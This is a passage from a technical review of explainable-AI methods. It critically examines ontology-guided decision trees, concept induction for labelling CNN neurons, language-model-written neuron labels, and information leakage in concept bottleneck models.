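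Gender raises the opposite problem. The algorithm chose it as the first feature in the small loan tree from Trepan Reloaded, and Confalonieri and colleagues explain that the weighting favoured it over being married or self-employed. They also suggest that including gender in a tree could help identify bias in a network. It could prompt someone to look for bias. But the algorithm promotes gender because the ontology treats it as a general concept, so its position in the tree is weak evidence that the network discriminates. An auditor would learn more from the ordinary Trepan tree, or from changing each applicant's gender and running the network again.

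The researchers argue that people understand the new trees so much better that a small loss of fidelity is well worth it. *TREPAN Reloaded*, an earlier version by Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2019), adds that anyone who refused any loss of fidelity would have to reject every surrogate that falls short of 100%, and would be left with a network that nobody understands.

This is a good answer to someone who objects to losing a tenth of a percentage point. The more serious objection is that the ontology can remove the true reason from the tree with little effect on fidelity, as happened in the bail experiment when the explanation could not mention race or gender. The algorithm could instead give a missing feature a low weight rather than zero, so that a feature the network relied on heavily could still get into the tree. The bank could also compare the two trees and investigate any feature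 the ontology had removed.

The bank could also learn a tree from the data instead of using one to explain a network. Confalonieri and colleagues reply that the trees C4.5 learned from the data were roughly twice as complex as the extracted ones, by a measure that combines the number of leaves with the number of branches leading to them. But the C4.5 trees' accuracy was within one point of Trepan Reloaded's on both datasets. C4.5 also dates from 1993, and newer programs that search for the best small tree produce much more compact ones, which the bank could use directly. Keeping the network makes more sense for heart disease, where it was over eight points more accurate than any of the trees. Even that advantage is uncertain, since Craven and Shavlik's network scored ten points lower on the same dataset, averaged over ten different test sets.

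### Grouping economic indicators

Background knowledge can also organise a tree without penalising any feature for being too specific. In *Concept Tree*, Renard, Woloszko and colleagues (2019) sort features into groups and require each test to use features from only one group. They tried this on 134 monthly indicators of the US economy, which the dataset's documentation already divided into eight groups, including the labour market, housing and prices. Their black box was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. It predicted with 82% accuracy whether unemployment would fall.

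Ordinary Trepan had produced tests that mixed indicators from several groups. It had also used one employment figure on the left side of the tree and another on the right. The two figures are so closely correlated that either would probably have worked. Grouping them makes this clear to readers, who might otherwise think the difference meant something.

Renard and colleagues also formed groups automatically by putting together indicators with a correlation of at least 0.9. Comparing these with the experts' groups gives some idea of what the experts' knowledge contributed. The columns show the number of conditions per test, all of which had to hold:

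| Fidelity | One condition | Three conditions | Five conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trepan | 74% | 72% | 71% |
| Experts' groups | 65% | 76% | 73% |
| Groups from correlations | 71% | 75% | 71% |

Most of these figures varied by four to nine points across test sets, so the small differences mean little. The lowest figure is plausibly due to the rule that a group could appear only once on any path through the tree. With one condition per test, a path could therefore use only one labour-market indicator. Renard and colleagues suspect that the rule is too strict.

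With three or five conditions, the experts' groups did not measurably reduce fidelity or improve it over groups that a program can find by itself. Their advantage is that they have names, since a test labelled "labour market" is easier to discuss than one labelled "cluster 3". Renard and colleagues relied on economists' judgement that the trees were more readable and did not measure how well people performed using them.

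### Inventing more realistic patients

Trepan Reloaded and Concept Tree use knowledge to restrict what the tree can test. An ontology could do more for faithfulness by improving the inputs with which the algorithm queries the network. *Doctor XAI* (Panigutti, Perotti and Pedreschi, 2020) takes this approach to explain individual predictions by Doctor AI, a network that predicts a patient's diagnoses at the next hospital visit from past ones.

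The diagnoses come from ICD-9, an international classification that arranges diseases in a hierarchy. Code 276.4, for example, is a mixed acid-base disorder and belongs to group 276, disorders of fluid, electrolyte and acid-base balance. Doctor XAI first uses the hierarchy to find similar patients. It measures the similarity of two codes by

$$\text{sim}(c_1,c_2)=\frac{2\,d(L,R)}{d(c_1,L)+d(c_2,L)+2\,d(L,R)}$$

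where $R$ is the root of the hierarchy, $L$ is the lowest group that contains both codes, and $d$ counts the steps between two points. If $L$ is three steps below the root and both codes are one step below $L$, their similarity is 6/8, or 0.75. Codes with only the root in common score 0. This lets the algorithm recognise that a broken hand is more like a broken wrist than like food poisoning. It combines the scores into a distance between visits and then between whole medical histories.

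Next, Doctor XAI takes the $k$ most similar patients and creates variants of them by deleting groups of related diagnosis codes. A patient with seven different codes has 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations of deletions. If the codes belong to three groups, there are only 2³ = 8, and each deletion removes a whole condition. Without an ontology, the researchers draw the value for each diagnosis independently from a normal distribution, which can produce combinations of diseases that no patient has.

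The network labels all the variants, and Doctor XAI fits a decision tree to the results. The tree can't take a sequence of visits as input, so the algorithm turns each diagnosis into a number by adding 1/2 if it occurred at the last visit, 1/4 if it occurred at the visit before, 1/8 if it occurred at the one before that, and so on. A condition such as "584.5 is above 0.12" means that diagnosis 584.5 occurred at least once in the last three visits. The explanation consists of the conditions on the patient's path through the tree.

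Panigutti and colleagues tested three versions on 1,000 intensive-care patients. The network predicts several diagnoses at once, so they measured fidelity with an F1 score, which rewards overlap between two sets of predictions:

| Fidelity | $k=10$ | $k=30$ | $k=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontology for choosing patients and deleting diagnoses | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Ontology for choosing patients only | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
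| No ontology | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.78 |

Using the ontology only to choose similar patients gave no consistent benefit, so the improvement seems to come from the grouped deletions. This improvement was 0.12 with ten neighbours and nearly zero with fifty. The large gap at thirty is hard to trust, because fidelity without the ontology dropped to 0.47 there but was 0.77 and 0.78 on either side.

The comparison may also be biased towards the ontology. Panigutti and colleagues tested each tree on variants unseen in training, but these apparently came from the same version of the algorithm as the training examples. Patients who differ only by a few deleted groups of codes may be easier to predict. On the patients whose predictions needed explaining, the trees agreed with the network at least 98% of the time in all three versions. A fairer test would use the same set of realistic patients for every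 version. A further control could delete random groups of codes to see whether the medical hierarchy matters.

The network predicted diagnoses poorly. Its ten most confident predictions contained 35% of the diagnoses patients went on to receive, while repeating each patient's most frequent past diagnoses found 38%. The fidelity results may therefore not hold for a more accurate network. The paper measures the length of the rules but not whether they help clinicians. A later section covers how clinicians respond to explanations.

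### Describing parts of molecules

An ontology can also provide terms for what another explanation method highlights. Graph networks classify objects made of connected parts, such as molecules. GNNExplainer marks the atoms and bonds that most influenced a network's prediction, but the user has to recognise that a marked nitrogen atom with two oxygen atoms forms a chemical group. *Combining Sub-Symbolic and Symbolic Methods for Explainability* (Himmelhuber, Grimm et al., 2021) automates this step for a network that predicts whether a molecule causes mutations.

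They used DL-Learner, a program that searches an ontology for class expressions that cover given positive examples and exclude negative ones. The positive examples were the molecules that the network labelled as mutagenic, and the negative examples were the rest. One expression it found was "has structure some nitrogen dioxide". They ran the search both on whole molecules and on only the parts that GNNExplainer had marked, and kept every expression that separated the two classes with more than 50% accuracy.

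For a particular molecule, the system lists the expressions that apply and the facts and axioms that prove they do. For example, it might state that the molecule contains a certain structure, that the structure is a hetero-aromatic ring of size five, and that all such rings are rings of size five. A list of marked atoms cannot provide such a proof. The proof shows that the molecule fits the description, but not that the network used the property.

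Some of the expressions explain very little, such as "has atom some carbon", which was true of every molecule. Expressions from whole molecules averaged 56% accuracy for mutagenic predictions and 59% for non-mutagenic predictions, compared with 50% for guessing. Expressions from the marked parts were 77% accurate for mutagenic predictions.

Himmelhuber and colleagues report average fidelities of 0.81 to 0.99, but they define fidelity differently, as the share of the atoms and bonds behind an expression that GNNExplainer also marked. This assumes that GNNExplainer is right about the network. One expression with a perfect score was "has atom some hydrogen".

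They are particularly pleased with "has structure some phenanthrene", because phenanthrene is a strong sign that a molecule causes mutations and GNNExplainer had not revealed it. The expression is chemically plausible, but DL-Learner found it by comparing whole molecules, and phenanthrene could be common among the molecules labelled mutagenic even if the network responds to something else in them.

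The overlap with GNNExplainer was lower when the network was wrong. For mutagenic predictions, it averaged 0.96 when the network was correct and 0.66 when it was incorrect. For non-mutagenic predictions, the averages were 0.82 and 0.44. A chemist might use a low score as a warning, although the test included only 55 incorrect predictions and the researchers did not try this with users.

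## Naming hidden neurons from an ontology

Himmelhuber and colleagues searched an ontology for expressions that described a network's predictions. The same kind of search can label a single hidden neuron, using inputs that strongly activate it as positive examples and inputs that barely activate it as negative ones.

Early attempts to name neurons did not use ontologies. Network Dissection, which Bau, Zhou and others introduced in 2017, used photographs in which people had outlined colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. It marked the region of each photograph where a neuron responded strongly and measured how well that region matched each outlined concept. A common measure of the match is the shared area divided by the combined area. If a neuron responds to 100 pixels, a lamp occupies 80, and 60 belong to both, the score is 60/120, or 0.5. Mu and Andreas later allowed logical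 combinations of concepts and found that some neurons responded to an abstract concept and others to several unrelated things. But outlining objects pixel by pixel is slow and expensive, and the names can only come from the annotators' list.

### Concept induction

Concept induction only needs to know which objects appear in a picture, and it can use a much larger vocabulary. Its inputs are a knowledge base $K$ and two groups of examples that $K$ contains facts about, the positive ones ($P$) and the negative ones ($N$). Ideally, it finds a class expression $E$ with

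$$K\models E(p)\ \text{ for all } p\in P,\qquad K\not\models E(n)\ \text{ for all } n\in N$$

The symbol ⊨ means that a statement follows logically from the knowledge base. So $K$ must imply that every positive example belongs to $E$, and must not imply this for any negative example. The second condition does not require $K$ to rule out that a negative example belongs to $E$. If nobody recorded the crosswalk in a photograph, $K$ does not imply that there is one, and the program treats the photograph as having no crosswalk.

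Usually no expression separates the examples perfectly, so the program ranks candidates by coverage, the share of examples that they put on the correct side:

$$\text{coverage}(E)=\frac{|\{p\in P: K\models E(p)\}|+|\{n\in N: K\not\models E(n)\}|}{|P\cup N|}$$

Suppose 5 photographs activate a neuron strongly and 95 barely activate it. If "crosswalk" is true of 4 of the 5 and 1 of the 95, its coverage is (4 + 94)/100, or 98%. An expression true of none of the photographs has a coverage of 95%. High coverage is therefore weak evidence for a label when few photographs activate the neuron strongly.

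### A neuron for crosswalks

Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, applied this method to an image network that recognises ten kinds of scene, including bathrooms, kitchens, highways and streets. The network classified 86.5% of the validation images correctly. They labelled the 64 neurons of its dense layer, a late layer whose neurons they expected to respond to whole objects rather than to lines and colours.

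The procedure for each neuron was as follows:

1. Run 1,370 photographs through the network and find the neuron's maximum activation.
2. Put photographs that reach at least 80% of the maximum in $P$ and those that reach at most 20% in $N$. Ignore the rest.
3. Link each photograph to a hierarchy of about 2 million classes, derived from Wikipedia, by matching the names of its annotated objects exactly to class names.
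4. Search for the class expression with the highest coverage, using a fast program called ECII.
5. Download new photographs from Google Images, with the label as the search term, and check whether they activate the neuron.

In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, neuron 1 had a maximum activation of 10.90. Its positive examples were the photographs that reached 80% of that maximum (8.72), and its negative examples were those at or below 20% (2.18). The best expression was "cross walk", with a coverage of 0.994. Dalal and colleagues then retrieved 233 photographs of crosswalks and used 186 of them for the first test. The neuron was active for 165 of the 186 (88.7%), and for 28.9% of the photographs retrieved with other neurons' labels.

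They call a label confirmed if at least 80% of the photographs for that label activate the neuron. They then test confirmed labels for significance on the remaining photographs, which for neuron 1 were 47 pictures of crosswalks. The neuron's average activation was 4.17 for these and 0.67 for photographs of other things, a difference far too large to attribute to chance.

It is unclear how strongly a neuron had to respond to count as active. Both versions of the study give a threshold of 80% of the maximum, but the published averages rule this out. If 43 of the 47 crosswalk photographs had reached 8.72, as the earlier version reports, their average would be at least 7.98, and the published average is lower. A threshold of zero fits the numbers much better. For all 20 neurons in the significance test, the median activation on other labels' photographs is zero when fewer than half of those photographs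 count as active, and above zero otherwise. So a label probably passed if its photographs produced any response, however weak.

### Active for the wrong pictures

Confirmation does not depend on how often other pictures activate the neuron. Neuron 43 has the confirmed label "central reservation", the strip that divides the two sides of a motorway. It was active for 95.5% of photographs of central reservations and for 85.0% of photographs retrieved with the other labels. A label picked at random from the study would therefore have had a good chance of passing the 80% test for this neuron.

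The consequences for a user depend on how common the labelled thing is. Let $\pi$ be the share of pictures that show it, $t$ the neuron's activation rate on those pictures, and $u$ its rate on the others. When the neuron is active, the chance that the label applies is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)u}$$

If one picture in ten shows a crosswalk, a picture that activates neuron 1 has a 25% chance of showing one. For neuron 43 and central reservations, the same calculation gives 11%, barely above the assumed base rate of 10%. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024), by the same research group, acknowledges this problem and proposes giving users an estimate of how likely a label is to be correct when its neuron is active.

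Most of the neurons did not get a confirmed label. Fourteen of the 64 were never active, and 30 of the other 50 failed the test. Two of those that failed had labels with a coverage of 0.999. The one labelled "paper towels, jar" was not active for any of the 87 photographs retrieved with that label, and the one labelled "spatula, nuts" was active for only 2.4% of its photographs. Many of these labels probably arose because only two or three photographs reached 80% of the neuron's maximum, so almost any odd pair of objects they shared would separate them from the rest.

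*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2026) repeated the procedure with a different network and different photographs. Labels were confirmed for 32 of 64 neurons, and 29 of these passed the significance test. One neuron was again labelled "crosswalk", and was active for 81% of crosswalk photographs and 23% of others. This is some evidence that networks trained on street scenes tend to develop such a neuron. Six neurons were labelled "snowy mountain", one of the ten categories the network had learned to recognise. A neuron near the output that helps to recognise a category will naturally respond to pictures of it, so this label reveals less about how the network works than "crosswalk" does. Many neurons again responded to pictures that did not match their labels. The "fence" neuron, for example, was active for 78%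 of the photographs retrieved with other labels.

### The comparison with CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4

Dalal and colleagues compared concept induction with two methods that do not use an ontology. One of them, CLIP-Dissect by Oikarinen and Weng, needs no annotations. It uses CLIP, a network trained on images together with text, to score how well words fit each test picture. It then labels a neuron with whichever of the 20,000 most common English words has scores that best match the neuron's activations across the pictures.

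In the other method, the researchers gave the language model GPT-4 lists of the annotated objects in a neuron's positive and negative pictures. They asked it for three classes of objects or general scenarios that described what only the positive pictures had, and kept one.

They concluded that concept induction outperformed both alternatives, but the ranking depends on what one counts:

| | Concept induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
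|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a confirmed label | 20 | 8 | 27 |
| Distinct confirmed labels | 19 | 5 | 14 |
| Neurons that also passed the significance test | 19 | 8 | 25 |
| Average activation rate of confirmed neurons on other labels' pictures | 56% | 54% | 49% |
| Mean accuracy of concept classifiers | 0.915 | 0.916 | 0.876 |

GPT-4 named the most neurons, and the neurons it named were active for somewhat fewer of the wrong pictures. Concept induction was ahead only on the number of distinct labels. Dalal and colleagues prefer this count because a repeated label may add no new insight. But several neurons can respond to the same thing, in which case it is correct to give them the same name. GPT-4 labelled four of its confirmed neurons "street scene" and another four "living room", which is plausible for a network trained to recognise streets and living rooms.

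The gap in distinct labels is also smaller than reported. Dalal and colleagues count 19 distinct labels for concept induction and 12 for GPT-4 after the significance test, but their results give 18 and 14. For concept induction, "building" failed the test, and two of the remaining 19 neurons share the label "skyscraper". For GPT-4, "living room" and "urban street scene" each failed for one neuron but remain confirmed for others. One of these two failures may be a misprint, since its z-score of −2.4 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.016 and the paper gives 0.164. However, GPT-4's 14 labels include "kitchen" and "kitchen scene", which hardly count as different.

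It is more informative to compare the labels that the methods gave to the same neuron. Here the brackets show how often the neuron was active for the label's own pictures and then for pictures retrieved with the method's other labels:

| Neuron | Concept induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cross walk (89%, 29%) | restaurants (32%, 34%) | street scene (92%, 30%) |
| 16 | mountain, bushes (87%, 25%) | bathroom (2%, 32%) | urban landscape (74%, 28%) |
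| 41 | open fireplace, coffee table (89%, 16%) | bedroom (65%, 34%) | living room (95%, 42%) |
| 49 | footboard, chain (89%, 67%) | bedroom (96%, 56%) | bedroom (96%, 36%) |

Concept induction produced the better label for neuron 16, and GPT-4 the better one for neuron 49. For neuron 1, "cross walk" and "street scene" both pass, and the test cannot distinguish them because a photograph of a crosswalk normally shows a street. The wrong pictures that activated this neuron included photographs of central reservations, fire hydrants, and roads with cars. Dalal and colleagues suspect that other parts of the road may have triggered it, in which case "cross walk" is too narrow. Photographs of streets without crosswalks, or with the crosswalk edited out, would be a better test.

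The methods also differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of the ontology. CLIP-Dissect worked from the pictures, whereas the other two methods worked from lists of objects. GPT-4 was given the object list for only one negative picture per category because its input length was limited, while concept induction used all the negative pictures. The GPT-4 prompt also invited general scenarios, which may be why GPT-4 mostly gave names of rooms and scenes. Each method's second percentage comes from a different collection of pictures, so small differences between them mean little.

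Unlike the other rows of the comparison, the last gives the accuracy of the concept classifiers. For each concept, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise pictures of it from the activations of all 64 neurons together. The table shows results for linear classifiers; with nonlinear ones, the means are 0.915 for concept induction, 0.926 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.889 for GPT-4. Dalal and colleagues point out that concept induction supplied 69 concepts and CLIP-Dissect only 22, and that the mean for concept induction's best 22 is 0.960, but choosing the best third of any set of results will raise its average.

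The accuracy of these classifiers is also weak evidence that a neuron's label is right. CLIP-Dissect labelled one neuron "mississauga", after the Canadian city, although pictures of Mississauga activated it less often than other pictures did. The linear classifier for "mississauga" was still 93% accurate. Similarly, no picture of paper towels and jars activated the neuron with that label, but a linear classifier recognised jars with 97% accuracy. Evidently the layer as a whole contained information about jars that the neuron named after them did not. This fits Craven and Shavlik's point that networks spread a meaningful property across many neurons. The earlier version of the study mentions that labelling groups of neurons instead is difficult because 64 neurons can form about $2^{64}$ groups.

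### Would a plain list of words do as well?

One could test what the ontology contributes by running the same search twice on the same examples, once with the Wikipedia hierarchy and once with only the names of the annotated objects. If both runs confirmed equally many labels, the hierarchy would have contributed nothing. A third run, with the subclass relations rearranged at random as a control, could show whether the actual relations matter. Neither Dalal and colleagues' comparison nor the replication by Sen Sarma and colleagues includes such a run.

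A hierarchy could help in principle. Suppose half of a neuron's positive pictures show a sink and the other half show a bathtub. Neither word covers all of them, but with the axioms Sink ⊑ PlumbingFixture and Bathtub ⊑ PlumbingFixture, the search can find the label PlumbingFixture, which does. A list of words can't do this unless someone has already tagged every picture with "plumbing fixture".

But the confirmed labels are mostly names of particular things, such as "night table", "tap" and "soap dispenser", which annotators could have marked directly, so a plain list may well have produced most of them. The size of the hierarchy is also less of an advantage than it seems, because the great majority of its 2 million classes can't describe any of the pictures. A class can do so only if it matches one of the annotated objects or lies above a class that does.

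Dalal and colleagues argue that a curated hierarchy would be more valuable in a specialised field such as medical diagnosis, where a list of common English words lacks the right terms. That is plausible, but a specialised word list would also supply those terms. The hierarchy in their study was not closely curated, and they describe both it and its links to the pictures as products of heuristics, with some imperfections. They chose to describe pictures by their objects mostly because suitable data were available. They think neurons probably also respond to things like contrast, colour and the position of lines, but the hierarchy had no classes for these attached to the pictures.

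### From a label to a decision

Even a correct label would not show that the neuron affects the network's decisions. The crosswalk neuron might have almost no influence on whether the network outputs "street". None of these studies switched off a labelled neuron to see what changed.

The test would be easy for this network. If the 64 neurons feed the output directly, as the last hidden layer does, each neuron adds its activation times a weight to each scene's score. With an activation of 4 and an invented weight of 0.5, neuron 1 would add 2 points to the score for "street". Researchers could list these contributions for any photograph and attach the labels to produce an explanation such as "street, mainly because of the crosswalk".

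The contributions would be exact, but the neurons' labels might still be wrong. Neuron 1 would have the same weight and add the same 2 points if it responded to any road marking, not just crosswalks. Removing only the crosswalk from a photograph and measuring how much the neuron's activation and the score drop would test both the label and the neuron's influence.

### Measured textures in agricultural images

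*Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) applies concept induction to networks that apparently exploit the background of an image. An earlier study had trained networks to recognise crops, weeds and plant diseases, then tested them on patches of 20 by 20 pixels from the corners and centre of each picture. Most patches contained little or nothing of the plant. On one dataset with two classes, the networks still classified 91% of the patches correctly.

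Object names are useless for such patches, so the researchers described each patch with 338 measurements of texture, edges, intensity and shape. They divided the range of each measurement into intervals and represented each interval as a class. DL-Learner could then return an expression like "has a value between 0.105 and 0.150 on this texture filter". They analysed four kinds of network at three depths, for five datasets and five patch positions.

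They searched for expressions on 70% of the patches and tested them on the rest. An expression had to pass a significance test and reach a minimum effect size, Cliff's delta:

$$\delta=\Pr(a^+>a^-)-\Pr(a^+<a^-)$$

Here $a^+$ is the neuron's activation for a random patch that fits the expression, and $a^-$ is its activation for a random patch that does not. The required value of 0.33 means that, if there are no ties, the patch that fits has the higher activation in about two-thirds of these comparisons. This is a better test than the one in the scene study because it penalizes an expression when the neuron also responds to patches that do not fit it.

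Of 105,000 combinations of a neuron and a family of measurements, 48,013 reached the final test and 13,164 passed, which is 27.4% of those tested and 12.5% of the total. The average pass rate was 40.2% in the middle layers, 26.9% in the layers after those and 12.0% in the deepest layers.

Part of this decline comes from the choice of measurements. Edge measurements and Gabor filters, which respond to stripes of a given width and direction, had the highest pass rates (64.5% and 60.9%), but the researchers tested both only in the middle layers. A language model, Claude Sonnet, had chosen which families of measurements to test at each depth, based on its predictions of what the layers represent. However, the pass rate also fell for a family of texture measurements tested at all three depths, from 55.2% to 46.6% and then 33.6%. So the depth effect seems to be real for at least some measurements.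 It may mean that deeper neurons respond to things that simple measurements cannot describe.

The pass rate did not follow the networks' reliance on background:

| Dataset | Patch accuracy above chance, in percentage points | Expressions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 41.1 | 29.0% |
| OpenSprayer | 20.2 | 22.0% |
| Cassava | 13.6 | 19.2% |
| Sugarcane | 7.8 | 40.5% |
| Oxford flowers | 0.7 | 28.0% |

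There was little reason to expect a match, because the pass rate shows how well the measurements describe the neurons, while the patch accuracy shows how much the background reveals about the class. A neuron that detects edges will respond to edges in a patch of soil whether or not the network uses the soil to identify the plant. Dalal and colleagues note that their associations do not establish which properties influence the networks' decisions.

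The study also provides only weak evidence that background knowledge helps. Its ontology consists of measurements divided into intervals, and its only hierarchy places each interval under the measurement it came from. The ontology contains nothing about plants, soil or farming. An ordinary decision tree trained on the same 338 numbers could express similar conditions, so the results support the search and the held-out test more than the ontology.

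### Reading concepts from many neurons

Since a concept can be spread across a layer, another approach is to train a small classifier that recognises it from many activations. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2021), in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, did this for three networks that classified drawings of trains. They also wrote an ontology in which, for example, a passenger car is a wagon with a circle inside, a freight train has at least two freight wagons, and a train is of type B if it is either a passenger train or a long freight train. The networks learned only from pictures labelled by train type, and were about 99% accurate.

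For each concept, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite trained a classifier on 800 sets of activations from one of the networks. As they expected, the classifiers generally worked best for concepts that help to infer the network's output according to the ontology. "War train" is one of these concepts for type A trains. A classifier that used all 10,480 activations recognised it with 97.2% accuracy, and one that used four reached 99.3%. "Passenger train" was much more spread out in the type B network, and its classifier needed 1,107 activations to reach 94.3%. On average, the classifiers needed only 5% of the activations to do about as well as with all of them.

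The ontology's axioms then connect the recognised concepts to the network's output in a proof, which a list of words cannot do. When the type B network correctly classified one train, the classifiers detected "long train" and "freight train" but not "passenger train". The first two imply "long freight train", which implies type B. For 85.5% to 94.2% of the test pictures, depending on the network, all the proofs used only concepts that the classifiers had identified correctly.

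"Correctly" here means that the concept was true of the picture. The proof would be the same even if the network had reached its answer in some other way. For example, the classifiers could detect "long train" fairly well in the type C network, although train length does not help to infer type C from the ontology. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite explain that most type C trains in the dataset were long. The network may therefore have been using length as a shortcut, but length would not appear in any proof of type C, because the proofs contain only what is needed to derive the type from the ontology. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite acknowledge that their proofs are plausible justifications and do not necessarily represent how the network reaches its outputs.

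The classifiers are useful even without the proofs. An unexpected concept that is easy to detect, such as "long train", suggests a shortcut, which researchers can test by changing the length of the trains in the pictures.

### Labels from language models

For networks that process text, researchers increasingly have a language model write the labels. Usually, the model reads passages that strongly activate a neuron, or a feature of a sparse autoencoder, and describes what they have in common. Researchers then check whether the description predicts the activations on new passages. This method needs no ontology or annotations, and the label can be any phrase, including one that no existing hierarchy contains.

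Such freedom doesn't ensure that a description picks out the right unit. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) tested this with descriptions of the words or parts of words that activate several sparse-autoencoder units together. It collected everything that fitted a description and looked up the corresponding unit. On average, only 19% of what that unit covered fitted the description. For "farming terms", the lookup led to a unit for everyday nouns in German, French, Spanish and Portuguese. Neuron 43 has the same problem, since its label fits some, but far from all, of the inputs that activate it.

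Dalal and colleagues object to using GPT-4 or CLIP because the explanation method is then a black box too. With concept induction, a reader can trace which annotated objects and axioms led to a label. If the label turns out to be wrong, they can look for a missing annotation or a bad link in the hierarchy. But being able to trace a label has no bearing on whether it is right. The label is a guess about what activates the neuron, and the test on new pictures is the same whether the guess came from a logical search or a language model. One could therefore collect candidates from both, along with a plain list of words, and keep the label that best separates the pictures that activate the neuron from those that do not.

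## Networks with concepts and logical rules built in

To build a concept bottleneck model, people first choose a list of concepts and annotate the training examples with them. Training then pushes one neuron to represent each concept, and the model computes its output from those neurons alone. In contrast, a label that researchers attach to a neuron only after training is a guess, because nothing in the training made the neuron stand for that concept.

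### From an X-ray to a grade

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the design its name. Earlier versions from 2009, for recognising faces and animals, had fallen behind ordinary networks in accuracy. In the new version, one network $g$ turns an input $x$, such as an X-ray of a knee, into concept values $\hat c$, such as the narrowing of the joint space. A second network $f$ turns those values into the output $\hat y$, which here is a grade for the severity of arthritis:

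$$\hat c=g(x),\qquad \hat y=f(\hat c)$$

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

- Independent training fits $g$ to the annotators' concept labels and fits $f$ to those same labels. In use, $f$ receives the predictions of $g$, which it never saw in training.
- Sequential training fits $g$ first and then fits $f$ to its predictions.
- Joint training fits both at once, by minimising

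$$\sum_i\Bigl[L_Y\bigl(f(g(x_i)),y_i\bigr)+\lambda\sum_j L_{C_j}\bigl(g_j(x_i),c_{ij}\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $L_Y$ is the error in the output and $L_{C_j}$ is the error in concept $j$. A large $\lambda$ puts more weight on predicting the concepts accurately. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network whose concept neurons need not represent the intended concepts.

They used 36,369 knee X-rays with ten concepts and 11,788 photographs of birds with 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The grades for the X-rays run from 0 to 3, and the birds belong to 200 species. X-ray errors in the table are root-mean-square errors, and bird errors are percentages:

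| Model | Error in grade | Error in species | Error in X-ray concepts | Error in bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 | 9.3% |

The bottleneck did not make predictions worse on the X-rays, and a sequential model trained on a quarter of them did about as well as the ordinary network trained on all of them. On the birds, the bottleneck raised the error by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points. The ordinary network has no concept neurons, so linear classifiers were used to predict the concepts from its activations. They predicted the concepts clearly less well than the bottleneck models did, which is a reason to train a network with the concepts one wants rather than look for them afterwards. Even so, with an error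 of 3.4% over 112 attributes, the bottleneck model gets almost four attributes wrong per bird.

Koh and colleagues also pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species appeared in one kind of place during training and another during testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test pictures and the joint model 48.2%. Several species share an attribute such as black wings, so that attribute appears against several backgrounds in training, which makes the joint model less likely to rely on any one of them.

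### Correcting a concept

If a radiologist notices that the model mistook a flaw in the image for a bone spur, she can set that concept to zero and let $f$ recompute the grade. An ordinary network offers no such control, because even when some combination of its neurons predicts bone spurs well, it is unclear how to change the activations to remove only the bone spur concept.

Koh and colleagues simulated these corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the annotators' labels. Correcting two concepts reduced the error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. After all ten corrections, the independently trained model was the most accurate, presumably because its second part had learned from true concepts. But corrections slightly increased the error of a joint model trained with a $\lambda$ of only 0.01. They also worked less well when $f$ was linear, for reasons Koh and colleagues could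 not explain.

For the birds, a large gain required correcting several groups of attributes. As Koh and colleagues say, that result is optimistic because it assumes that people never misidentify an attribute and that all birds of a species look alike. No radiologists or birdwatchers took part in either simulation.

### What a value of 0.93 can hide

The concept neurons usually pass on a probability, which can carry more information than a yes or no. Suppose a bank's model has the single concept "steady job", and 100 applicants all have steady jobs. Fifty will repay and fifty will default. A predictor given only the fact that they all have steady jobs can do no better than guess. But joint training might lead $g$ to give 0.97 to the applicants who will repay and 0.93 to those who will default. If $f$ approves everyone above 0.95, it is right about all 100 applicants.

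This is leakage. Both values round to 1, so the concept is 100% accurate and an accuracy check finds nothing wrong. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information that the soft values $\hat c$ add about the output $y$ once the yes/no concepts $c$ are known:

$$I(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid \hat c,c)$$

In the example this is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which is all the information there is about who will repay.

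A refused applicant would see the explanation "steady job: 93%", which has nothing to do with the refusal. An accurate correction can also make the decision worse. If a loan officer confirms that the applicant has a steady job and sets the concept to 1, the value passes 0.95 and the model approves someone who will default.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found leakage in the X-ray task by training models with only one concept each. If such a model passed on only its concept, it could hardly do better than a predictor given the concept's true value. Those predictors had errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, so they were passing on much more than the concept.

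They hoped that independent training would avoid the problem. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that sequential training leaks too, even though $g$ learns the concepts without seeing the outputs. They trained $g$ to recognise two concepts in handwritten digits, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on pictures that contained neither digit. They then trained $f$ to tell odd digits from even ones using only these two values. Both concepts were false for every picture, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

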